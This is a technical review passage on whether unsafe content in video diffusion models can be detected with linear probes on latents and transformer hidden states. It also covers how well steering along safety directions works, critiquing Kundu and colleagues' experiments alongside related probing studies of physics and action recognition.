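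Safety labels probably vary in the same way. A label that depends mostly on how much of the frame has a certain look, such as one for a screen full of flames, should behave like the ball's size. A small weapon is more like the ball's speed, since a probe may detect it only from the right part of the frame. A label that depends on how an event unfolds may resemble gravity, about which a linear probe can recover very little from the latent. None of these studies measured where real safety categories fall on this scale.

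### A linear map gives a picture, and a nonlinear classifier judges it

Work on image models helps explain what a linear readout can and can't extract. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, wanted to stop unsafe images partway through denoising. Decoding every intermediate latent with the normal decoder is slow, so they replaced the decoder D with a linear map plus an offset:

picture = W·z + b

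They chose W and b to minimise the squared difference from D(z). About 100 pairs of latents and images were enough to produce recognisable pictures at 128 × 128 pixels. The smallest of these maps has 12 parameters, just enough to turn four latent channels into red, green and blue at each position. Such a latent is therefore something like a small, rough picture whose colours can be recovered with a linear map.

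Yang and colleagues next filter out the picture's fine detail, where noise dominates, and pass the result to a vision transformer that decides whether the image is unsafe. They trained the transformer from pretrained weights, first on late, clean steps and then on earlier, noisier ones. A vision-language model labelled the training images, and people labelled the test images.

After 20 of 50 denoising steps, F1 was between 0.86 and 0.90 on the five image generators used in training. On four other generators, for which Yang and colleagues fitted a new linear map but no new classifier, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. The lowest score, 0.739 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, was only slightly above the 0.731 of an off-the-shelf detector that flagged every image. Accuracy distinguishes the two better, at 80% for the method and 58% for the detector.

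Only the last stage of this pipeline is nonlinear. The blur F is a linear operation too, so if a linear classifier with weights a could judge the blurred pictures, its score would be

a·F(Wz + b) = (WᵀFᵀa)·z + a·Fb

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the latent's coordinates plus a constant, so it is a linear probe on the latent. Any linear classifier that works on the pictures therefore gives an equally good one on the latent. Yang and colleagues didn't try a linear classifier, so their results don't prove that one would fail. But few people would expect a weighted sum of pixels to recognise nudity or violence reliably, and these rough pictures give little reason to expect more from the latent.

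Early detectors of adult images counted the pixels whose colour fell within a range associated with skin. Unlike a picture's average colour, this count isn't a linear function of its pixels. For example, a frame that is half red and half white has the same average colour as one that is pink all over, but only the second has pink pixels. A linear probe on a pooled latent can use the average colour, which may be enough to detect some adult content. It can't count the positions that look like skin, because that requires a threshold at each position before averaging. The convolutional networks of Khatri and Prabhu can do this.

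### From the clean latent to the noisy latent

Most of these results concern clean latents, while Kundu and colleagues steered the noisy latent. Adding random noise to a clean latent can't increase the usable information a linear probe can extract from it.

To see why, take any probe on the noisy latent x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·ε, where x₁ is the clean latent and ε is the noise. Its score is

w·x_t + b = t·w·x₁ + b + (1 − t)·w·ε

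The last term averages to zero over the noise, leaving the score of a linear probe on the clean latent with weights t·w. The log loss is convex in the score, so random variation around an average score cannot lower the average loss. The probe on the clean latent therefore does at least as well as the probe on the noisy one. The same holds after pooling, as long as both latents are averaged in the same way.

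The loss depends on the noise level. Suppose one coordinate of the clean latent has class averages 2 apart and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A probe on it has an AUC of 0.92. With noise of standard deviation 1, the AUC falls to 0.84 at t = 0.5 and 0.56 at t = 0.1. Pooling recovers much of this loss, but only for properties that fill the frame.

The measurements show the same decline. At the highest noise level that Kneifl and colleagues tested, where the signal is a hundredth as strong as the noise, the input baseline was at chance for every property they plotted. The F1 score of Yang and colleagues' nonlinear detector rose from about 0.75 at early steps to 0.95 near the end.

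The bound doesn't strictly apply to a model's own sampling, because the starting noise helps determine the finished video and so isn't independent of the label. A noisy latent might therefore contain linear information about the outcome that the bound doesn't account for, although none of these studies looked for it. Probing the clean latent first is still sensible, because a clear failure there makes success in the noisy latent unlikely, and a success shows roughly how much signal the noise could obscure.

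### Latents built from semantic encoders

The results so far come from autoencoders trained mainly to reconstruct pictures. Linear probes for ordinary labels, such as the object in a picture, did far better on latents built from a pretrained vision network. Part of that advantage could come from having more dimensions, since a DINOv2 token has 768 coordinates and Wan's latent has 16 channels. But most of the advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues compressed their DINOv3 features.

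VideoRAE and V-RAE apply this approach to video. In a model built on either, many safety categories might be linearly separable in the clean latent itself.

These latents can be harder to generate. Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, trained image generators on DINOv2 features and measured their quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). A standard transformer scored 5.50 when it predicted the clean features and 16.56 when it predicted the velocity, which is Wan's training target. They attribute the gap to the noise included in the velocity, which the network has to carry through every layer to the output. When they gave the network four parallel streams to carry information between layers, the scores fell to 3.93 and 3.98. The problem therefore looks solvable,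 and semantic latents may become more common.

Some features aren't linearly accessible even in the latent of a semantic encoder. Ghorbani cites a study of frozen image encoders in which a linear probe reached only 55.5% on IntPhys 2, while statistics of how the features change between frames detected violations of physics. Nothing about encoding images one at a time would make events linearly separable, even if the encoder separates objects and scenes well. Unsafe objects and nudity are therefore better candidates for a linear probe on such a latent than harms that depend on what happens over time.

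A result about Wan's latent may not hold for a model built on V-RAE, or the reverse. A fair comparison would encode the same labelled safety videos with both autoencoders, average both latents over the same grid and frames, and tune a separate linear probe for each. This needs no diffusion model, so it takes much less compute than the tests on hidden states.

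## What linear probes find in the transformer's hidden states

Kundu and colleagues conclude that hidden states encode safety linearly, but they don't report how accurately a linear probe predicts safety on held-out videos. Their evidence comes from analysing the supervised PCA directions and steering with them. Other researchers have tested linear probes on the hidden states of video models, but for physical properties and human actions rather than safety.

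### What the safety analyses measure

Kundu and colleagues found that their supervised PCA score rises steadily from block to block and concluded that safety information accumulates as the hidden states pass through the network.

Because the score depends on the scale of the activations, it can rise with depth even without any signal. Suppose safe and unsafe videos don't differ at all in some block. The averages of n₁ safe and n₀ unsafe videos still differ by chance, and the expected squared distance between them is V(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where V is the variance of the pooled activations, summed over all dimensions. Putting this distance into the formula for a two-class score, 2(n₁n₀/N)²‖μ₁ − μ₀‖², gives

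expected score with no signal = 2(n₁n₀/N)·V

With 250 videos in each class, this is 250V, so a block with four times the variance gets four times the score from noise alone. A real difference between the classes adds to the score, but the raw score doesn't show how much comes from that difference. Dividing the score by 2(n₁n₀/N)V would fix this, because the result averages about 1 when there is no signal, whatever the scale of the activations. An increase with depth would then support the claim.

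Each block adds its output to a running total, so activations often grow with depth. Kundu and colleagues don't report activation sizes for each block, so it is unclear how much of the rise in the score is due to this growth.

Video transformers also have extremely large values in a few dimensions. In *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that these dimensions stay the same, and that the values are largest in the tokens of the first latent frame and also appear at the edges of the other frames. They are most pronounced early in denoising, when Kundu and colleagues record the hidden states.

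These spikes probably explain less of the rise than general growth would. Even a huge value cancels when one class average is subtracted from the other, if it is identical in every video. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports that the size of the spikes in the image model Stable Diffusion 3 depends mainly on the denoising step and hardly on the text. If the same is true of video models, the spikes would differ little between safe and unsafe videos.

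The finding that one direction captures about 68% of the "safety-relevant variance" is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure is a share of the covariance between activations and labels and doesn't measure how far apart the classes are. With binary labels, the share is always 100%, even if the labels are random. With several category labels, it depends on how the activations are distributed. If one direction accounts for 68% of the variance among the pooled activations, shuffled labels would give a first component with a share of about 68% or more. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would show whether the real figure is unusual.

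Kundu and colleagues also plot the hidden states along the top two components. They connect each unsafe video to its steered version from the same prompt and starting noise, and colour the points using two classifiers, one of which was not used to find the direction. Steering moves the videos into the safe region according to both classifiers.

The agreement between the classifiers is reassuring, but the result is mainly evidence about steering. Adding a direction to the hidden states necessarily moves them along that direction, and the comparison is between unsafe videos and their steered versions rather than between unsteered safe and unsafe videos.

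The paper's two descriptions of those unsteered videos are hard to reconcile. According to the discussion, their projections form separate safe and unsafe humps, but according to the caption of an earlier plot, safe and unsafe videos are "diffusely distributed". An AUC on new prompts would measure how well the safe and unsafe videos separate.

### Safety probes on image models

Image generators provide closer evidence about safety. The method in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) uses a linear readout to stop generating unsafe images early. It summarises each activation channel at a few early steps, in the passes with and without the prompt. It sets the alarm threshold on a separate set of safe examples. The model already computes both passes for classifier-free guidance, so the readout adds little computation.

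*What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) extracts features from the attention heads of diffusion transformers to find and suppress risky content. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each example the label of the most similar one, classified 1,500 of these features most accurately at early steps and was still about 94% accurate at the last step. The paper attributes the early peak to the model interacting more directly with the text at that stage.

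A safety probe that works very early may be detecting information from the prompt. Nobody has reported whether a video model's hidden states predict safety better than the text vector alone.

### Physical plausibility

Plausibility benchmarks avoid the prompt problem because their matched videos already exist. In three models, Esmati and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each block and noise level, using hidden states averaged over all tokens.

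Linear probes on Wan's 1.3B model averaged 81.27% accuracy at the midpoint between noise and video, across all blocks and every category of IntPhys and InfLevel. Probes on V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, a video encoder trained to predict the representation of missing parts of a video, averaged 71.36%.

Wan's best single block reached 88.90%, which is slightly optimistic because Esmati and colleagues chose the block using the same held-out videos they scored it on. The average over blocks avoids this problem but favours models in which the signal extends over many blocks, so an encoder with excellent information in a few layers could have a lower average.

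In all three models, the probe on the best block was more than 76% accurate at every noise level except for completely clean latents. Accuracy was lowest in the first two blocks and highest between about 60% and 75% of the way through the network.

Esmati and colleagues trained one probe per block on all of IntPhys, so a single direction in each block had to detect objects that vanish, change shape or jump to a new place. This is encouraging for the idea of a single safety direction, but these events have more in common than the categories of unsafe content do, since each involves an object changing in a way it shouldn't.

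Accuracy was much lower on harder videos. On IntPhys 2, it was between roughly 55% and 68% for every model, including the encoders. The ranking of the diffusion models also changed. Wan had been the most accurate on the easier benchmarks, and Esmati and colleagues tentatively suggested that its narrower hidden states made it encode the events in a scene ahead of fine texture. On IntPhys 2, LTX-Video was the most accurate of the three, despite having the widest hidden states.

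### Whether diffusion models beat video encoders

A second comparison gives a different ranking. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) added noise to videos and probed the 13-billion-parameter LTX-Video alongside several encoders. They used both a linear probe on the average of all tokens and an attention probe, which reads the tokens separately and learns which ones to combine.

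For the IntPhys 2 scores in the table, a scene counts as correct only if both physically possible versions look more plausible than both impossible ones, so random guessing gets 17%. The other benchmark, MVP, has pairs of similar videos with opposite answers, and a probe must get both right, so random guessing gets 25%. VideoMAE, in the last row, is an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of a video.

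| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attention | MVP, linear | MVP, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |

LTX-Video matches or beats both encoders with linear probes but comes last with attention probes, so the claim that diffusion models represent physics better than encoders depends on the type of probe. For linear probes, the two studies broadly agree that a simple average of a diffusion model's hidden states is about as informative as an encoder's, or more so.

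The linear probe on LTX-Video did best at a noise level of 0.1 on IntPhys 2 but 0.8 on MVP, so a safety study that records only one denoising step could easily miss the best one.

### What corrupting a block can show

Esmati and colleagues added noise to one block at a time, at every denoising step. The noise was half the normal spread of values within each token. They then used the trained probes to rate each damaged video against an undamaged one generated from the same starting noise.

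The early blocks mattered most in Wan. CogVideoX-2B was even more sensitive in its first few blocks, with a smaller rise in sensitivity in later ones. LTX-Video was sensitive in its first and last blocks and less so in the middle.

It is unclear how much of this is about physics, because the probes learned from undamaged simulated clips and might rate any damaged video as implausible. Scoring the same videos for sharpness or colour would help, since a block that affects those scores as much as plausibility isn't specific to physics. Human ratings of plausibility would help more.

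### Speed, momentum and gravity

Kneifl and colleagues predicted exact quantities instead of making yes-or-no judgements. They fitted ridge regressions to 200 simulated videos per scenario, tuned the penalty on training videos only, and tested on held-out videos. When they shuffled the targets between videos, the average R² was −0.056, as expected when the targets no longer match the videos.

The table gives R², averaged over blocks, for their three models when signal and noise have equal weight. "All" is the average over all tokens, and "ball" is the average over the tokens around the moving balls.

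| Quantity | Wan, all | Wan, ball | CogVideoX, all | CogVideoX, ball | Open-Sora, all | Open-Sora, ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Total momentum of two balls | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Strength of gravity | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

Probes on the hidden states of Wan and CogVideoX could decode the motion of a rolling ball even at the highest noise level, where probes on the input had failed. Probes on Open-Sora's hidden states could do so only when the input was much less noisy.

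As the noise decreased, probes on the transformer's input came to predict speed about as well as probes on its hidden states, but not gravity. Even at the lowest noise level tested, R² for gravity and for the angle of a thrown ball was at least 0.40 higher from the hidden states than from the input. The transformer had combined evidence from several frames and made the result easy for a linear probe to read near the ball. In a single latent frame, R² for gravity was 0.41 to 0.81 from the hidden states, compared with about 0.1 from the clean latent.

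Tokens also carry information about events at other moments in the video. In Wan, a probe on tokens from before a collision predicted a ball's speed after it, with an R² 80% as high as that of a probe on tokens from after the collision. The ball's speeds before and after the collision were almost unrelated across videos, so the probe couldn't have predicted the later speed from the earlier one. This suggests that tokens from the first second of a clip could be used to detect violence that happens later, because attention connects all the frames.

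Kneifl and colleagues found these quantities from the first few blocks through the last, with a peak in the early to middle blocks. In Esmati and colleagues' results, plausibility peaks later, probably because the model has to compute how an object is moving before it can represent whether the movement is plausible, although the two studies also used different versions of the models.

Changes other than a new background also hurt probes on averages over all tokens. With the same readjustment of scale and offset, Kneifl and colleagues got a median R² of 0.77 when a can replaced the ball, but only 0.10 with a new camera angle and about zero with five balls instead of two. Probes on the tokens around the objects transferred well in Wan and CogVideoX, with medians of 0.88 and 0.91 over all the changes, but poorly in Open-Sora, with 0.30. Open-Sora's probes had done well on several quantities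 in the original scenes, so a good score on familiar scenes doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer.

### Actions and captions

Recognising unsafe content is probably more like recognising an action than like measuring gravity. In *Gen4U*, King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026) studied Veo 3, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, and the open-weight Wan 2.2. They added noise to existing videos and gave the models a generic prompt, such as "A video of a scene", so that the text wouldn't reveal the answer.

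A linear probe and an attention probe were trained on Veo 3 to recognise 174 everyday actions, some of which look very similar, such as pouring something and pretending to pour it. The linear probe worked best about 70% of the way through the network, with 60% noise. The attention probe worked best slightly deeper, at about 80%, with 30% noise.

King and colleagues suggest that at high noise the model represents the scene as a whole, so averaging the tokens preserves the useful information, while at low noise that information is concentrated in particular tokens. An attention probe can pick out those tokens, but averaging dilutes them. The attention probe also has 6 million parameters, compared with the linear probe's 1 million. King and colleagues argue that this difference can't fully explain the attention probe's advantage, because the advantage is small at 90% noise in the early and middle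 blocks.

With data augmentation, the attention probe reached 72.6%, about the same as the 72.2% for a V-JEPA encoder. Both kinds of probe did much worse in the deepest layers, where the network must turn its representation back into a prediction for the latent.

For Wan 2.2, King and colleagues instead took 1,024 videos with captions, found each video's ten nearest neighbours in the hidden states, and counted how many of those neighbours' captions were also among the ten nearest to its own caption in a language model. The overlap was largest about 25% of the way through the model, again at 60% noise. This shows where the model groups videos by meaning without any training on labels. A linear probe can ignore most dimensions and use a few informative ones, so it could still do better in a later block.

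The studies don't agree on a single best place:

| Source and model | Property | Readout | Best depth | Best noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esmati and colleagues, Wan 1.3B | Plausibility | Linear | Block 22 of 30 | Similar over a wide range |
| Esmati and colleagues, CogVideoX-2B | Plausibility | Linear | Block 21 of 30 | Similar over a wide range |
| Esmati and colleagues, LTX-Video 2B | Plausibility | Linear | Block 17 of 28 | Similar over a wide range |
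| Kneifl and colleagues, Wan 14B | Motion | Linear | Early to middle | High noise already works |
| King and colleagues, Veo 3 | Actions | Linear | About 70% | About 60% |
| King and colleagues, Veo 3 | Actions | Attention | About 80% | About 30% |
| King and colleagues, Wan 2.2 | Similarity to captions | Nearest neighbours | About 25% | About 60% |

### Do models know more than they show?

Esmati and colleagues describe video diffusion models as knowing "more than they show", because probes can detect implausible events even though the models often generate them. However, they tested the probes on benchmark clips and did not test whether a model's hidden states can be used to predict that the video it is generating will become implausible.

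Ghorbani tested this on motion models by checking whether a layer adds any information beyond what an equally capable probe can read from the model's own estimate. The model calculates that estimate from its hidden states and the noisy input, so the estimate can't contain information that both lack.

With tuned readouts, the layer added nothing for balance or flight in MDM. For flight, which depends on whether a foot is touching the ground, the AUC was 0.976 from the estimate and 0.971 from the layer. In MotionDiffuse, the R² for dynamic balance was 0.12 higher from the estimate than from the layer.

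The exception, the fall rate of jumps, held up under further checks. Giving the readout the prompt's text vector did not change the gain of 0.077 in R² a fifth of the way through denoising, so the gain didn't come from information in the prompt. The timing of the jump doesn't fully explain the gain either, because it was still 0.069 in frames where the estimate already showed the body in the air.

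The gain then shrank as the estimate improved. It was 0.043 at 40% of denoising, under 0.02 at 60%, and indistinguishable from zero at 80%. In MDM's 1,000-step version it was 0.076 overall, but only 0.021 when Ghorbani compared motions from the same prompt at the same frame. In MotionDiffuse it was 0.025, and one repeat of the fitting showed no gain. So hidden states can be more informative than the estimate, but here the advantage was small and temporary.

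Video may differ from motion because a video model's estimate is a latent, which has to go through a decoder and a classifier before anyone can judge its content. A motion model's estimate consists of joint positions and similar values, from which balance is easy to calculate. A linear probe would take far less compute than decoding and classifying the video estimate, so it could be a useful monitor even if the hidden states contained nothing that those steps couldn't recover.

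Ghorbani also worked out how much computing such an early warning can save. Suppose the alternative is to finish each sample, check it, and try once more if it fails. If a share p of samples fail and the early check comes after a fraction τ of the work, a perfect detector saves

(1 − τ)·p/(1 + p)

of the computing. For floating bodies in MDM, with p = 0.094 and τ = 0.22, this is 6.7%. On the SafeSora prompts, 48% of Wan2.1-1.3B's videos are unsafe, so a perfect check after a fifth of the work would save 26%. In ordinary use, with perhaps 1% unsafe videos, it would save less than 1%. Early stopping is therefore worth much more on a service under attack than on one with mostly harmless requests.

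When labels mix different kinds of cases, a linear probe can score well overall but poorly on one kind. A linear probe on MDM predicted the downward acceleration of airborne bodies with an R² of 0.82, but about three quarters of the frames in that test came from bodies that floated without falling, so the probe could score well by telling floating from falling. On the bodies that did fall, a linear probe reached an R² of only 0.27. A safety probe could similarly get a high overall score by detecting nudity while missing most other harms, so it needs a separate score for each category.

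### How far these results carry over to safety

Together, these studies make it likely that a linear probe on hidden states would separate many safe and unsafe videos on new prompts. The hidden states of several video models linearly encode what objects are doing, and in Veo 3 they distinguish actions that differ only in detail. Telling a fight from a hug should be no harder than that, and nudity, blood and fire may be easier to detect because they look distinctive.

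The results provide little evidence about harms that depend on context. A deepfake of a politician may show only an ordinary speech and be harmful because the politician never gave it. No study of motion or actions suggests that the model represents that fact. Hateful content may also depend on symbols or stereotypes that these benchmarks don't include.

Most of these probes were also applied to existing videos, whereas a safety monitor has to predict what the model will generate. Ghorbani's experiment is closer to this situation, but it used motion models and tested for physical properties.

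### Where to start with a safety probe

For Wan2.1-1.3B, block 22 is a sensible first choice because linear probes for plausibility worked best there in the same model, while the last few blocks are a poor place to start. Block 15 should come next because Kundu and colleagues steer there, followed by block 7 in case the early peak in Wan 2.2 also appears in the smaller model.

A noise level of 60%, which is t = 0.4 in Wan's notation, is a good main setting for a linear probe. A second setting at t = 0.1 would test how early a warning is possible. Choosing these settings by t is better than choosing them by step number, because samplers often take more of their steps at high noise, so the noise level at the halfway step may be above 50%.

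The simplest pooling is the average over all tokens, with every dimension standardised so that massive activations don't dominate. It needs only 1,536 weights and matches what Kundu and colleagues did. Leaving out the first latent frame and the border of each remaining frame would check whether the massive activations affect the result, and would leave 11,200 of the 14,040 tokens. Averaging over the whole clip within each cell of a 4 × 4 grid gives 24,576 numbers and is more likely to detect a small weapon.

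Three blocks, two noise levels and two kinds of pooling give 12 combinations for each pass, few enough to compare on validation prompts. The pass without the prompt is worth probing separately, because information about the prompt can reach it only through the noisy latent. An attention probe on the same tokens is a useful extra check. If it does much better than the linear probes on new prompts, the hidden states contain a signal that averaging removes, and a different pooling may make that signal linearly accessible.

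## Testing a direction by steering with it

A good probe score does not show whether the direction can be used to change a video. Steering with the direction is the obvious test. *Representation Without Control* (2026), a paper on language models, describes reading and steering together as a stronger test than either alone.

Kundu and colleagues steered at two sites. It worked in the hidden states and failed in the noisy latent.

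### Steering the hidden states

The method starts from the direction δ that supervised PCA finds for one block, scaled to length 1. On Wan2.1-1.3B, Kundu and colleagues then do the following:

1. Run the transformer normally up to block 15 of 30.
2. Add 5δ to each of the 14,040 tokens that the block outputs.
3. Rescale each of the 1,536 channels (the coordinates of a token vector) so that its overall size across the tokens is the same as before step 2.
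4. Run the remaining blocks normally to get the prediction.
5. Do the same in the pass without the prompt, then combine the two predictions as usual.
6. Repeat this for the first 25 of the 50 denoising steps and leave the last 25 alone.

They steer early because the first steps settle what the scene contains and roughly how it moves, while later steps mostly refine its appearance.

The rescaling in step 3 is there to prevent oversaturation and colour drift, but it also changes what the steering does. Suppose a channel has an average of m across the tokens and a standard deviation of s. After adding c to every token, the rescaling multiplies the channel by

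√(m² + s²) / √((m + c)² + s²)

If a channel has average m = 0 and standard deviation s = 1, adding c = 1 and then rescaling moves the average to 0.71 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.71. If m = 3, the average barely moves, from 3 to 3.07, while the standard deviation falls to 0.77. In a channel with a large average, the rescaling therefore undoes most of the shift and mainly makes the tokens more alike. With a very large c, every token in the channel ends up with almost the same value. The successful test therefore evaluated addition and rescaling together, and Kundu and colleagues give no safety rates for addition alone.

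Treating both passes alike keeps the guidance formula from multiplying the shift by five. Steering only one pass of a video model might also work at a lower strength. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) added fixed vectors to the image model SD3.5-M and got better results from vectors that acted only on the pass with the prompt.

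The right steering strength varies a lot between models, from 5 for Wan2.1-1.3B to 410 for the image-to-video version of CogVideoX-5B in the settings Kundu and colleagues list. They suggest estimating it from the ratio of the averaged hidden state's length to its cosine with δ, raised to the power 1.3, so doubling the ratio would mean steering about 2.5 times as hard. One of the data points behind this rule is uncertain, because the paper gives Allegro's strength as 3 in one place and 30 in another.

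### Results on nine models

For each model, Kundu and colleagues generated 500 pairs of videos, each with one steered and one unsteered video made from the same prompt and starting noise. The quality columns below give the share of pairs in which VideoAlign, a model that scores generated videos, scored the steered video higher. A share of 50% means steering made no difference to quality.

| Model | SafeSora safety rate | Visual quality | Motion quality | SafeWatch-Bench safety rate | Visual quality | Motion quality |
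|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 0.56 → 0.92 | 62.0% | 56.5% | 0.29 → 0.54 | 76.0% | 75.5% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.45 → 0.60 | 54.0% | 52.0% | 0.30 → 0.39 | 56.0% | 42.0% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 0.52 → 0.72 | 51.5% | 80.0% | 0.24 → 0.44 | 46.5% | 79.0% |
| Mochi-1 | 0.41 → 0.62 | 49.0% | 52.5% | 0.44 → 0.50 | 55.5% | 48.0% |
| Allegro | 0.51 → 0.65 | 25.5% | 38.5% | 0.32 → 0.43 | 45.5% | 77.0% |
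| LTX-Video | 0.75 → 0.99 | 62.5% | 67.0% | 0.46 → 0.74 | 36.0% | 64.5% |
| CogVideoX-5B, from an image | 0.47 → 0.70 | 20.0% | 25.0% | 0.08 → 0.30 | 59.0% | 53.0% |
| LTX-Video, from an image | 0.50 → 0.77 | 12.0% | 50.0% | 0.06 → 0.58 | 38.0% | 64.0% |
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, from an image | 0.44 → 0.65 | 13.0% | 21.0% | 0.03 → 0.18 | 14.0% | 54.5% |
| Mean | 0.51 → 0.74 | 38.9% | 49.2% | 0.25 → 0.46 | 47.4% | 61.9% |

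Safety improved in all 18 comparisons. For Wan2.1-1.3B on SafeSora, steering yielded 100 more safe videos out of 500, a gain of 0.20 and far more than chance would produce. The method is still a partial defence, since on average more than half of the steered SafeWatch-Bench videos remain unsafe.

Kundu and colleagues say that steering preserves quality, which is fair for most of the text-to-video models. On SafeSora, VideoAlign scored the steered video higher for visual quality 51% of the time on average across the six text-to-video models, but only 15% of the time across the three models that start from an image. Some of the safety gain in those three could come from damage that hides or removes the unsafe content. That is much less likely for CogVideoX-2B or Wan2.1-1.3B, which became safer while keeping their visual quality.

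Neither quality score measures whether the video still matches the prompt. The paper's example pairs keep the scene's general composition and replace the harmful part, but examples can't show how often this happens. It would help to run the same steering on harmless prompts and check whether the videos still match them.

### Why middle blocks work

Kundu and colleagues also steered at different depths while keeping the strength fixed. Steering at early blocks had little effect, steering around the middle improved safety and kept quality near the baseline, and steering at late blocks ruined the video. They found the same pattern with the classifier trained on the other dataset.

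They explain it as a trade-off between steering at early blocks, where the model has not yet built a representation of what is unsafe, and steering at late blocks, after which too little computation remains to turn the shift into a different scene.

The architecture suggests why the second problem leads to collapse. The final layer turns each token into a patch of the prediction, with 64 numbers per patch in Wan (16 channels at four positions). If every token receives the same vector just before that layer, every patch changes in roughly the same way. This produces a tint or a repeating pattern over the whole frame, and the sampler adds it again at each of 25 steps. A shift added earlier in the network passes through many more blocks first. Meral and colleagues found that in SD3.5-M these blocks turn one shared shift into a different change for each token, which is necessary for replacing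 part of a scene.

Using the same steering strength in every block complicates the comparison a little. Activations often grow with depth, and if they do here, the same vector changes an early block's activations proportionally more. The early blocks' lack of response would then be stronger evidence that depth matters. Measuring the vector's size relative to each block's activations would show whether this is the case.

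### Steering the noisy latent

Kundu and colleagues adapted the second intervention from PolyJuice, a method for image models, and ran it only on Wan2.1-1.3B. They treated the latent at each denoising step as one list of 898,560 numbers. They used supervised PCA on the same kind of calibration set, 500 labelled videos, to find a separate direction δ_t for each step. During the first half of denoising, they added λδ_t to the latent at the end of every step.

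δ_t has a separate value for every channel, latent frame and position, unlike the vector for the hidden states. With binary labels, it is the average latent of the safe videos minus the average latent of the unsafe ones. Adding it is a bit like overlaying the same faint video on every clip.

| Prompts | Steering | Safety rate | Visual quality | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSora | None | 0.52 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
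| SafeSora | Noisy latent | 0.49 | 12.5% | 9.0% |
| SafeSora | Hidden states | 0.72 | 51.5% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | None | 0.42 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial | Noisy latent | 0.50 | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Adversarial | Hidden states | 0.79 | 56.5% | 83.0% |

The adversarial prompts come from a public set written to defeat safety measures. The hidden-state direction still came from SafeSora, so its gain on these prompts is good evidence that it isn't tied to the wording of the calibration prompts.

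For the noisy latent, the drop from 0.52 to 0.49 is only 15 videos out of 500. If steering changed the labels of a fifth of the videos, in either direction at random, the difference would have a standard deviation of 0.02, so the drop could easily be chance. The rise from 0.42 to 0.50 is 40 videos, which is harder to attribute to chance. But with quality this low, steering may have just destroyed some of the unsafe content. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much the damage alone can increase safety.

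Kundu and colleagues tried eight strengths. Up to λ = 5, the videos looked the same and the safety rate didn't change. From λ = 25, the videos collapsed into noise or single-colour frames. The results above use λ = 10, the only strength tested in between, so the claim that no intermediate strength works rests on one value. λ = 10 is also an odd choice under their stated rule of picking the strength with the highest safety rate among those that left the videos intact, because on SafeSora λ = 5 had a higher safety rate and better video quality. Reporting λ = 5 would have shown that the intervention has no effect, rather than that it destroys quality.

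The collapse isn't surprising. The starting noise has a length of about √898,560 ≈ 948, and each push has a length of 25, which is under 3% of that. But over 25 steps the pushes could add up to 625, about two thirds of the starting length, if they all pointed the same way and the model removed none of them.

### What the failure can't show

Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover a feature from the latents, so this experiment also needed a held-out probe score, which would have been easy to add. Kundu and colleagues already generated 500 unsteered evaluation videos, and saving their noisy latents would have let them compute an AUC along each δ_t. An AUC near 0.5 would have shown that those particular directions don't separate safe from unsafe videos, and a tuned probe could then have tested others.

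As a comparison between sites, the experiment has a different problem, because much more than the site changes:

| | Hidden states | Noisy latent |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per video used to find the direction | 1,536 | 898,560 |
| Pooling | Average over all tokens | None |
| What steering adds | The same vector to every token | A different value at every position |
| Rescaling afterwards | Yes | No |
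| Components combined, according to the appendix | 6 | 2 |
| Choice of where to steer | Could pick the best of several blocks | One site |

Kundu and colleagues point out a reason for leaving out the rescaling, which is that it would interfere with the noise schedule that determines how large the latent should be at each step. Leaving it out is still one of several differences between the two tests.

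The lack of pooling may matter most. Suppose the coordinates of the clean latent vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and safe and unsafe videos differ by 0.1 on average in each one. The true difference then has a length of 0.1 × √898,560 ≈ 95. At t = 0.1, the noisy latent contains only a tenth of that, about 9.5. Meanwhile, the averages of 250 safe and 250 unsafe videos differ by about 77 through chance alone. The cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is

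9.5 / √(9.5² + 77²) ≈ 0.12

so the two are nearly perpendicular. At t = 0.5 the cosine would be about 0.62. If the difference were the same at every position within a channel, averaging over positions first would bring it close to 1 even at t = 0.1. Real latents are less convenient, since neighbouring positions vary together, but the example shows how badly 500 videos can estimate such a direction.

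The sign of each δ_t is arbitrary, which is another possible source of error. Kundu and colleagues check the sign at the middle denoising step and, if it is wrong, flip all the directions together. This corrects the middle step, but the signs at other steps may still be wrong, in which case steering would push towards safety at some steps and away from it at others. Checking the sign at every step would take a few seconds of computing.

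The conclusion is also broader than the test. The paper's introduction says that linear accessibility fails in the latent space of "video models", but the latent experiment used one model and one set of directions.

### The case for the authors' explanation

Kundu and colleagues argue that the noisy latent consists mostly of noise and low-level pixel statistics, particularly early in denoising, so supervised PCA picks up differences in those statistics. Steering along the directions it finds changes colour and texture, and eventually corrupts the latent, without changing what the video depicts.

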